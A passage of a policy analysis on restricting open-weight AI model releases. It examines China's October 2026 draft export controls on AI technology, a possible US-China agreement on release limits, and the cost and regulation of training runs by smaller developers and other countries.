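In May the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to file a notice before publishing basic, general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would normally not publish core technology that affects national security.

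Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe several similar proposals by Chinese scholars. Huang Li, for example, wants to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in software. These proposals were not law, but they resemble the capability threshold that an American licensing law would need.

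Meanwhile, in the month or so before early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence. Two people familiar with the talks said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China.

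On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster's reading is that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled the balance. Webster points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. Webster's reading fits the other events of that month better. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech, while the ministry was still consulting companies about tighter controls, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted.

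### How the October draft works

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that are either prohibited from export or restricted, meaning that exporters need a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

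| Treatment | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Technology for generating malicious code; core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data; agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted, licence needed | Models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading abilities; technology for finding software flaws; some chip designs |
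| Restricted, automatic licence | Open-source release; deployment on the company's own cloud abroad |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public; access through APIs, websites and apps; lightweight versions on a user's own device |

Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry counts a transfer of restricted technology as an export if the technology moves from inside China to outside it. Alibaba would therefore be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a German customer's servers, but not if the customer sent questions to it through an API, which connects the customer's software to Alibaba's servers. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it required a licence for foreigners even to use Anthropic's models. Excluding API access from the Chinese controls protects Chinese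 companies' sales abroad, but it also leaves foreign competitors free to distil their models.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives three of the numerical thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion weights, and ability among the top ten in the world. The Biden administration used the same compute threshold in its AI Diffusion Rule.

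These thresholds can give different answers for the same model. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. K3 is therefore probably well below the computing threshold, though its 2.8 trillion weights put it far above the one for size. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models over the size limit. A developer could avoid that limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights. It could not easily avoid the top-ten test without making a worse model.

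### What it would mean for a new open model

The draft treats old and new releases differently. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not cover K3. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences.

If Moonshot trained a successor with 4 trillion weights and the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, the company would have to apply for a licence before uploading the weights, and officials would grant it almost as soon as they received the application. Moonshot could not skip the application by arguing that the weights are public, because they would become public only through the upload.

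The filing would be a light burden on Moonshot. Its larger effect would be to give the government advance notice of each major release and a procedure for refusing one. Officials could require permission to publish by replacing the automatic licence with an ordinary one. They could do this for one kind of model at a time, which is close to what Chen proposed.

The prohibited list could matter sooner. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that a company can get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a prohibited one. The draft restricts technology for finding software flaws and prohibits technology for generating malicious code, and GLM-5.3 can do both. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that anyone could already download the model by 22 October. The ban will hardly affect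 open models if officials apply it only to tools built for attacks, but if they apply it to any general-purpose model that can write attack code, developers could publish very few future frontier models. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the lawyers involved hope for clearer guidance.

One part of the notice took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting a foreign party take control of its owner. The ministry can extend this requirement to other situations by notice. Exporters must name the recipient and country and estimate the deal's value. These requirements suit a contract with one buyer much better than an upload to Hugging Face, where the developer doesn't know who the recipients are and charges them nothing.

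### Releases since the draft

Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account had an interest in reassuring people and did not name the models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that foreigners could use DeepSeek's models before this, so the registration did not open a new market.

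The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared, although the model exceeds the size threshold and was among the most capable in the world. Officials who wanted to informally freeze frontier releases while they finished the rules would have had strong reason to block this one first.

The consultation closed on 15 November, but that alone did not change developers' obligations. Registration continues until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the notice set no date for that. The ministries proposed their previous changes in January 2025 and adopted them on 15 July, with immediate effect, in MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would be final around late April 2027, and companies might get no warning.

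Releases had not slowed by early November. No open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro by 3 December, but a month without a new leader is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Moonshot took 100 days between releasing K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's. A real test will come when a Chinese company finishes a model clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

### Why Beijing might restrict releases

Hacking is the most likely reason for China to change its policy. A criminal or a foreign agency could use a published Chinese model against Chinese banks and power stations. The ministry cited this kind of misuse, including by non-state groups, as a reason for the October controls. Webster thinks cyber threats could lead China to favour control, though they had not done so by August.

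Another motive people often suggest is fear that open models might help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Webster doubts this, and the argument is convincing. Dissidents would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts, and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. Because the government controls the platforms, it has less need to control the weights.

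A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has better models. The first reason does not account for attackers who need only one rented cluster, and the second holds only while China is behind. If a Chinese model became the best in the world, publishing it would give the American government a better model than it had.

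### Why it might keep allowing them

Open models give China influence that it would struggle to buy. An industry ministry official said China's open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). In July, 29 countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will also come to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

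China is also short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had 5 percent as much as the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply about 14 percent. Publishing model weights helps Chinese chipmakers narrow the gap by letting them adapt their chips to the best available models. The companies that develop the models also have commercial reasons to publish them.

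Cheung and Wang add a security motive. Government offices, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data only if they have the weights. This is a good reason to share weights inside China but a weak reason to release them worldwide, since Moonshot could deliver them privately to a ministry and to Huawei's chip designers. If officials came to see foreign access as a danger, they could keep most of these domestic benefits without public release, though they would lose the influence abroad.

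### How Beijing might answer an American monopoly

An American national project would probably frighten Chinese officials more than Mythos did. They feared that the US government might use Mythos against them, and that government would control a national project directly. They might respond by merging China's laboratories, classifying the research and forbidding publication. The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai show that they have considered part of this. But the resulting draft would give open-source releases automatic licences, so alarm about one powerful American model was not enough to make Beijing end the open release of Chinese models.

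If a monopoly stopped selling access abroad, Beijing would gain a diplomatic opening and Chinese companies would gain customers. China could use the new organisation in Shanghai to offer free models to the countries that had lost access. It would give up little by doing so, as long as its published models were weaker than the American project's secret one.

China's response therefore depends partly on how far ahead the American project gets. If it moved far ahead, Chinese companies would have no unique abilities to protect and good reason to compete on openness. If China caught up, its best model would become a military asset that Beijing would not want released. The first outcome would be worse for a project meant to end open release, because Chinese developers would keep publishing models that are years behind the frontier but still good enough to be dangerous.

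Beijing seems most likely to do both, keeping one model secret for hacking and defence and letting companies publish weaker ones. Chen's tiers would fit that policy, as would the October draft if its prohibited list were read more strictly. Open models would then fall further behind the best Chinese model as well as the best American one.

### A mutual limit on release

In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chan describes the channel as being for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The countries had also agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. None of this limits the publication of models, but officials could use the dialogue to discuss a limit and the channel to warn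 that a newly published model was helping attackers.

A narrow agreement between the United States and China would have the best chance, for example that neither country will allow the publication of models that greatly help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Both governments fear criminals who could do these things. A limit on all frontier models would be much harder to negotiate because China publishes most of the strongest ones and would give up far more. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously chips, which would help it train better models.

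A limit on release would be easier to verify than a limit on training. To check that a country is not secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors would have to account for its chips and monitor its data centres. Anyone can see a published model, and either government could download and test it. Yuyuan Tantian correctly argues that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so even countries without a frontier laboratory could help.

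Testing a model after publication would be too late to prevent harm, so an effective agreement would need tests beforehand. The two sides would have to agree on which abilities to measure and what score is too high, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train for them. The developer would first have to remove the model's refusals. Inspectors could then question the model on the developer's premises without taking the weights away. Afterward, the developer could give them a fingerprint of the exact file they had tested, which anyone could compare with the file it later published.

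Inspectors could use the fingerprint to catch a developer that tested one model and released another. The fingerprint would not show whether a model that passed the tests could become dangerous with further training, so inspectors would have to try some of that training themselves. They would also learn a lot about how capable the other country's models were. An American project built to win a race would be reluctant to allow that, although it could keep its best model out of the inspections by never publishing it.

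Leaks would be the hardest violations to judge. If weights from a Chinese laboratory appeared anonymously on a file-sharing network, the Chinese government could blame a thief, and it might be telling the truth. The agreement would need security standards for unpublished weights and a way to investigate losses. An investigation would mean letting a rival's experts examine records that intelligence agencies would rather hide.

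The two governments would also differ in their ability to keep the promise. Beijing could refuse the automatic licence, but Washington would need a law against publication that survived the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. A national monopoly on large training runs would reduce this problem by leaving few Americans with a frontier model to publish. It might also convince Beijing that the agreement was a way to lock in an American lead, unless Washington offered to limit the project itself. Developers in France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates could still publish whatever the two powers had agreed to withhold, unless their own governments joined.

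## Training by universities, start-ups and other countries

Universities, non-profits, companies and governments outside China publish weights too. Most spend a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends, and their models are weaker. They would still matter to a national project, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year.

### What five developers spent

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models along with the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three other developers that do the same, including Hugging Face. Anyone with enough chips can repeat or change such a training run.

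The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Training and evaluating it took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, according to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, not counting salaries or earlier research. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the training data for the updated version at 6.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/85 of the 10²⁶ threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

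Ai2's newest language models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, meant for researchers with modest hardware. Ai2 has also lost researchers to Microsoft. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reported that Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team.

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, the day after Olmicro. The model has 1.1 trillion weights, and Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model and calculates that it was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release. Amazon (2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks from its own businesses, and Ergo came first. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine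 public benchmarks in the same comparison, so Ergo may be unusually well suited to Amazon's kind of work.

Amazon's announcement gives no training compute or cost, but both can be roughly estimated. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo as using 55 billion weights per token. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a little more than Alibaba used for Qwen3, the main run took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $18 million on H100s at $2 an hour. Later training by trial and error could add a good deal to both figures.

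Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a public model with 70 billion weights, and released it in September 2025. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The researchers say the chip-hours exclude failures and downtime, and estimate that a repeat would realistically take 4,096 chips about 90 days. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, or nearly $18 million at the same rate. Mozilla praises the project in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) for releasing its weights, data and training code. Apertus is not a frontier model, though, and neither it nor Olmo appears in Amazon's comparison.

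Mistral, the French company whose Miqu model leaked in 2024, has more money than either research group and sells its models commercially. It says it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, but it did not say for how long. Three months on those chips would have provided about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and cost $13 million at the same hourly price. The Brussels think tank CFG, in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, put Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. In Amazon's tests, the newer Mistral Large 4 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's previous generation. On Amazon's software engineering tasks, it scored 39, compared with 41 for Opus 4.8 and 85 for Opus 5.5.

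Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, has shown that a training run doesn't need to happen in one building. In late 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run used 1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²² operations. Renting all 112 chips for the full six weeks would have cost less than $250,000. The model was far weaker than the frontier models of its time. The company made INTELLECT-3, a much stronger model from November 2025, by further training a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, on a single cluster of 512 chips. That suggests the company cared more about building a good model than about proving that distributed training could produce one.

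| Model | Training compute (operations) | Computing cost at $2 per chip-hour | Could US law stop a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's Olmo 3, 32B | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.75 million | Yes |
| Amazon's Ergo | Undisclosed, perhaps 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Undisclosed, perhaps $18 million | Yes |
| Apertus, 70B | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | $12 million to $18 million | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | Undisclosed, perhaps 9 × 10²⁴ | Undisclosed, perhaps $13 million | No |
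| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 | About 6 × 10²² | Under $250,000 | Only the American part |

### Whom American law could reach

Congress could bar Ai2 and Amazon from training another such model, and both would probably obey. Amazon would have more to lose by refusing, since it sells cloud services to the government and would be an obvious partner for a national project. Even without a new law, officials could put pressure on Ai2 by declining to renew its public funding. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million for open models, about half of it public money.

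A monopoly that covered only the largest training runs would be less effective. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped Olmo 3 or INTELLECT-1, and probably not Ergo either. Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ in Ergo's main run. A threshold of 10²⁵ might cover Ergo, and one of 10²⁴ would cover Olmo 3. At 10²⁴, the government would be licensing university experiments that cost one or two million dollars.

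Congress could also order Prime Intellect to stop organising training runs and forbid Americans to contribute chips to them. But the company has published its training software, so people in other countries could organise runs without the company.

No American law would bind the Swiss universities or Mistral. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. The argument is persuasive about market share but less so about dangerous abilities, because Swiss and French developers publish much weaker models than the American companies could. Shutting down the American developers would therefore still remove some of the strongest models outside China. Brookings itself notes that investors have put far less money into open-weight start-ups than into OpenAI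 and Anthropic.

### National models that start from someone else's weights

Many governments have their own language model projects, but more than half of those that disclose their methods build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. As of January 2026, 50 of the 139 projects were building language models, and 40 of those 50 had disclosed how. Of the 40, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both.

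These 23 projects used outside models 36 times, because some used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile have national models built on Llama.

Developers build on existing open-weight models mostly because it costs less than training from scratch. For one version of Singapore's SEA-LION, developers further trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with an emphasis on South-East Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, this took about 76,000 chip-hours, or $152,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took nearly 80 times as many chip-hours. A smaller SEA-LION model built on Gemma needed 1,350 chip-hours, or about a week on a single server with eight chips.

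A national project could stop American companies from publishing new models for these countries to build on. Governments could keep using the versions of Llama and Gemma they already have, but they would need a replacement as those aged. For many, Qwen is the most likely choice. Only one project in the index used it before 2025, and during 2025 one more adopted it each quarter, including projects in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. European governments had already begun to favour training from scratch, which costs more but doesn't require anyone's permission.

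Either choice would add to the supply of open weights. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 projects had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. Most of these models are too weak to help an attacker much, since fine-tuning a model on a country's languages doesn't usually make it better at hacking or biology. The exceptions would be models from countries that want to reach the frontier themselves. Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea among those attempting it from scratch.

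### Controlling the large clusters

A monopoly's strongest tool would be control of large computing clusters. A developer needs thousands of chips before it has a model to publish, and the chips are much easier to find than a model file. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s. At the 560 watts per chip that the Apertus researchers assumed, these would draw about 18 megawatts, as much as 15,000 American homes use. Somebody has to supply that power, the cooling and the fast network that connects the chips. Only a few companies make suitable chips, so officials could also trace new ones from the factory.

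The government could require anyone who owned more than a certain number of linked chips to register them. Owners who rented out their chips would have to find out who was using them and for how long. The government would forbid private training runs above a set size, and inspectors would compare each data centre's electricity use and records with what its owner had declared. The United States is unusually well placed to do this because it has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

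Some governments have tried registration. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, their safety measures and their test results. Owners also had to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the European Union, a developer has to notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, because the law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

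A reporting rule would not forbid any training, but it would help officials identify which companies to watch. It would be less useful for small runs. A cluster of 1,024 chips, the size Ai2 used, draws little more than half a megawatt, which doesn't stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. A developer could also rent chips from several companies, each of which would see only part of the run, so those companies would have to share information about their customers.

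### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act might let a president attempt this without a new law, by claiming most of the country's computing capacity for defence, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. The Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, as well as compel companies to accept contracts. If "services and facilities" includes cloud computing, the government could claim existing data centres as well as new chips.

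Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. AI chips are probably scarce and critical enough, but it would be much harder to show that the government needed nearly all of them, especially if documents revealed that officials mainly wanted to keep the chips away from other people. A court might also apply *West Virginia v. EPA* and require clearer authority from Congress.

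Cost is another obstacle, because a company forced to accept a government contract still gets paid. Renting a million H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 billion a year, and the government would have to pay for every chip it wanted to deny to others, even those it left idle. The original 1950 Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, which weakens Ackerman's proposal to use the Act to seize the companies. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

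The Act is better suited to giving a national project first access to chips than to forbidding other people's training runs. A president who wanted to forbid them would have a much stronger legal basis with a new law.

### Chips abroad and runs over many sites

A law or an order would not remove the chips already in other countries. Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. At the speed per chip reached in training Apertus, JUPITER could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months and Alps in a little under a year. A government would not have to buy more chips, but it would have to give AI priority over the other research that scientists do on both machines.

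Washington would have some influence over these countries because they want newer American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have capped how many Switzerland could buy. American cloud companies also own many of the data centres in Europe, and Congress could require them to apply the same limits there. An ally might accept such conditions in return for access to the national project's models. It might also decide that it depended too much on the United States and invest more in its own chips and data centres. American controls on chip sales seem to have encouraged China to do this.

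Spreading a training run over many sites would weaken any rule based on the size of a single cluster. Normally the chips in a cluster exchange results after every training step, which requires extremely fast connections. In Prime Intellect's method, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 100 steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average the changes and continue training. For INTELLECT-1, this cut the data they had to exchange by a factor of about 400.

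The method becomes harder with larger models. If each site sends one byte per weight, it sends 10 gigabytes per exchange for INTELLECT-1, which takes 80 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need 2.8 terabytes and more than six hours. Over a 100-gigabit connection between data centres, the same exchange would take less than four minutes. Each site would also need enough memory to train the whole model. Volunteers with gaming computers therefore can't easily train a frontier model this way, but a company or government with a few dozen medium-sized data centres might.

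INTELLECT-1 used less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, so distributed training is still far from producing frontier models. A government could partly close the loophole by counting all the computing that goes into a model, wherever it happens. Inspectors would then have to recognise that several unremarkable clusters, perhaps with different owners and in different countries, were working on the same model.

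### How quickly the cost falls

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor r each year. A capability that first cost C then costs C/rᵗ after t years, and a developer with a budget of B can afford it when C/rᵗ = B. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r).

If a training run cost $1 billion and a university has $10 million, C/B is 100. The university reaches the same capability after about 4.2 years if r is 3, or 2 years if r is 10.

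The best-known estimate of r comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so r was about 2.8. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts r between 1.8 and 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that r had reached about 4. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and r may well be higher now. A value of 3 is therefore reasonably cautious, and using 10 shows what much faster progress would mean.

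| Budget, if the first run cost $1 billion | r = 1.8 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $2.75 million, the cost of Olmo 3 | 10 years | 5.4 years | 2.6 years |

By the same arithmetic, a legal threshold would quickly go out of date. If a dangerous ability first requires 10²⁶ operations, a training run the size of Apertus could reach it after about two and a half years at r = 3, and one the size of Olmo 3 after four. At r = 10, both could reach it within two years. To keep up, the government would have to lower its limit by a factor of r every year.

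Some of the assumptions behind these figures make them too high, and others make them too low. The formula holds the price of computing constant. If chips also gave 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.4. The formula counts only the successful training run, so a small group that also spends money on failed runs will take longer. It also assumes that the group starts from scratch. The group could start from the best open model, as SEA-LION's developers did, and pay only for the improvement, which might cost very little if the open model was already close to the target.

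More seriously, r may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that most of the measured gains came from methods that save more compute as runs get larger, such as the switch to transformers. Small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern continues, a university with $10 million should expect a lower r than a company with $100 million, and the waits in the bottom rows of the table are too short.

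According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Companies have also been spending more on each new model, so these rates reflect both better methods and more computing. Progress in the best open models is therefore not a good substitute for the estimates above.

The formula also implies that a project would gain little by making computing more expensive. If its purchases quadrupled the price for everyone else, the university would wait another ln(4) ÷ ln(3) = 1.3 years at r = 3, and about seven months at r = 10. A ban on large runs would be much more effective while it lasted, because a developer could not avoid it by paying more.

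### What secrecy and AI researchers would change

All these calculations assume that outsiders learn about better methods. If a national project classified its research, progress elsewhere would depend on what foreign laboratories, universities and small companies could discover themselves. If that cut r from 3 to 2 for everyone else, the university's wait would rise from 4.2 years to 6.6. This delay would be substantial, and would probably last longer than one the project could get by buying up chips.

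Secrecy would have to cover most of the important research to lower r substantially. Chinese laboratories now publish many of their methods, and Mistral and Ai2 publish some too, so r might fall only slightly. Outsiders could also rediscover a secret method, as academics did with public-key cryptography. If the project had secretly cut the computing needed to a ninth over two years and its methods then leaked, anyone who obtained them would get the full saving at once.

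AI systems that do research could raise r by trying far more ideas than human researchers can. At first this would mostly help the project, if it had the best of these systems and the most chips for testing their ideas. Outsiders would benefit similarly once open models became good enough to do the same work. If r stayed at 3 outside the project for two years and then rose to 10, the university would reach the $1 billion capability after about three years instead of 4.2.

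Outsiders might not get the full increase, because many ideas need to be tested in large experiments. Gundlach's results suggest that past methods mostly saved computing in very large runs. If the methods that AI researchers find do the same, a small developer would need a bigger cluster to benefit from them or even to check that they work. Control of clusters would then slow outsiders' research as well as their training runs. The effect would be weaker for methods that researchers can test on a few hundred chips.
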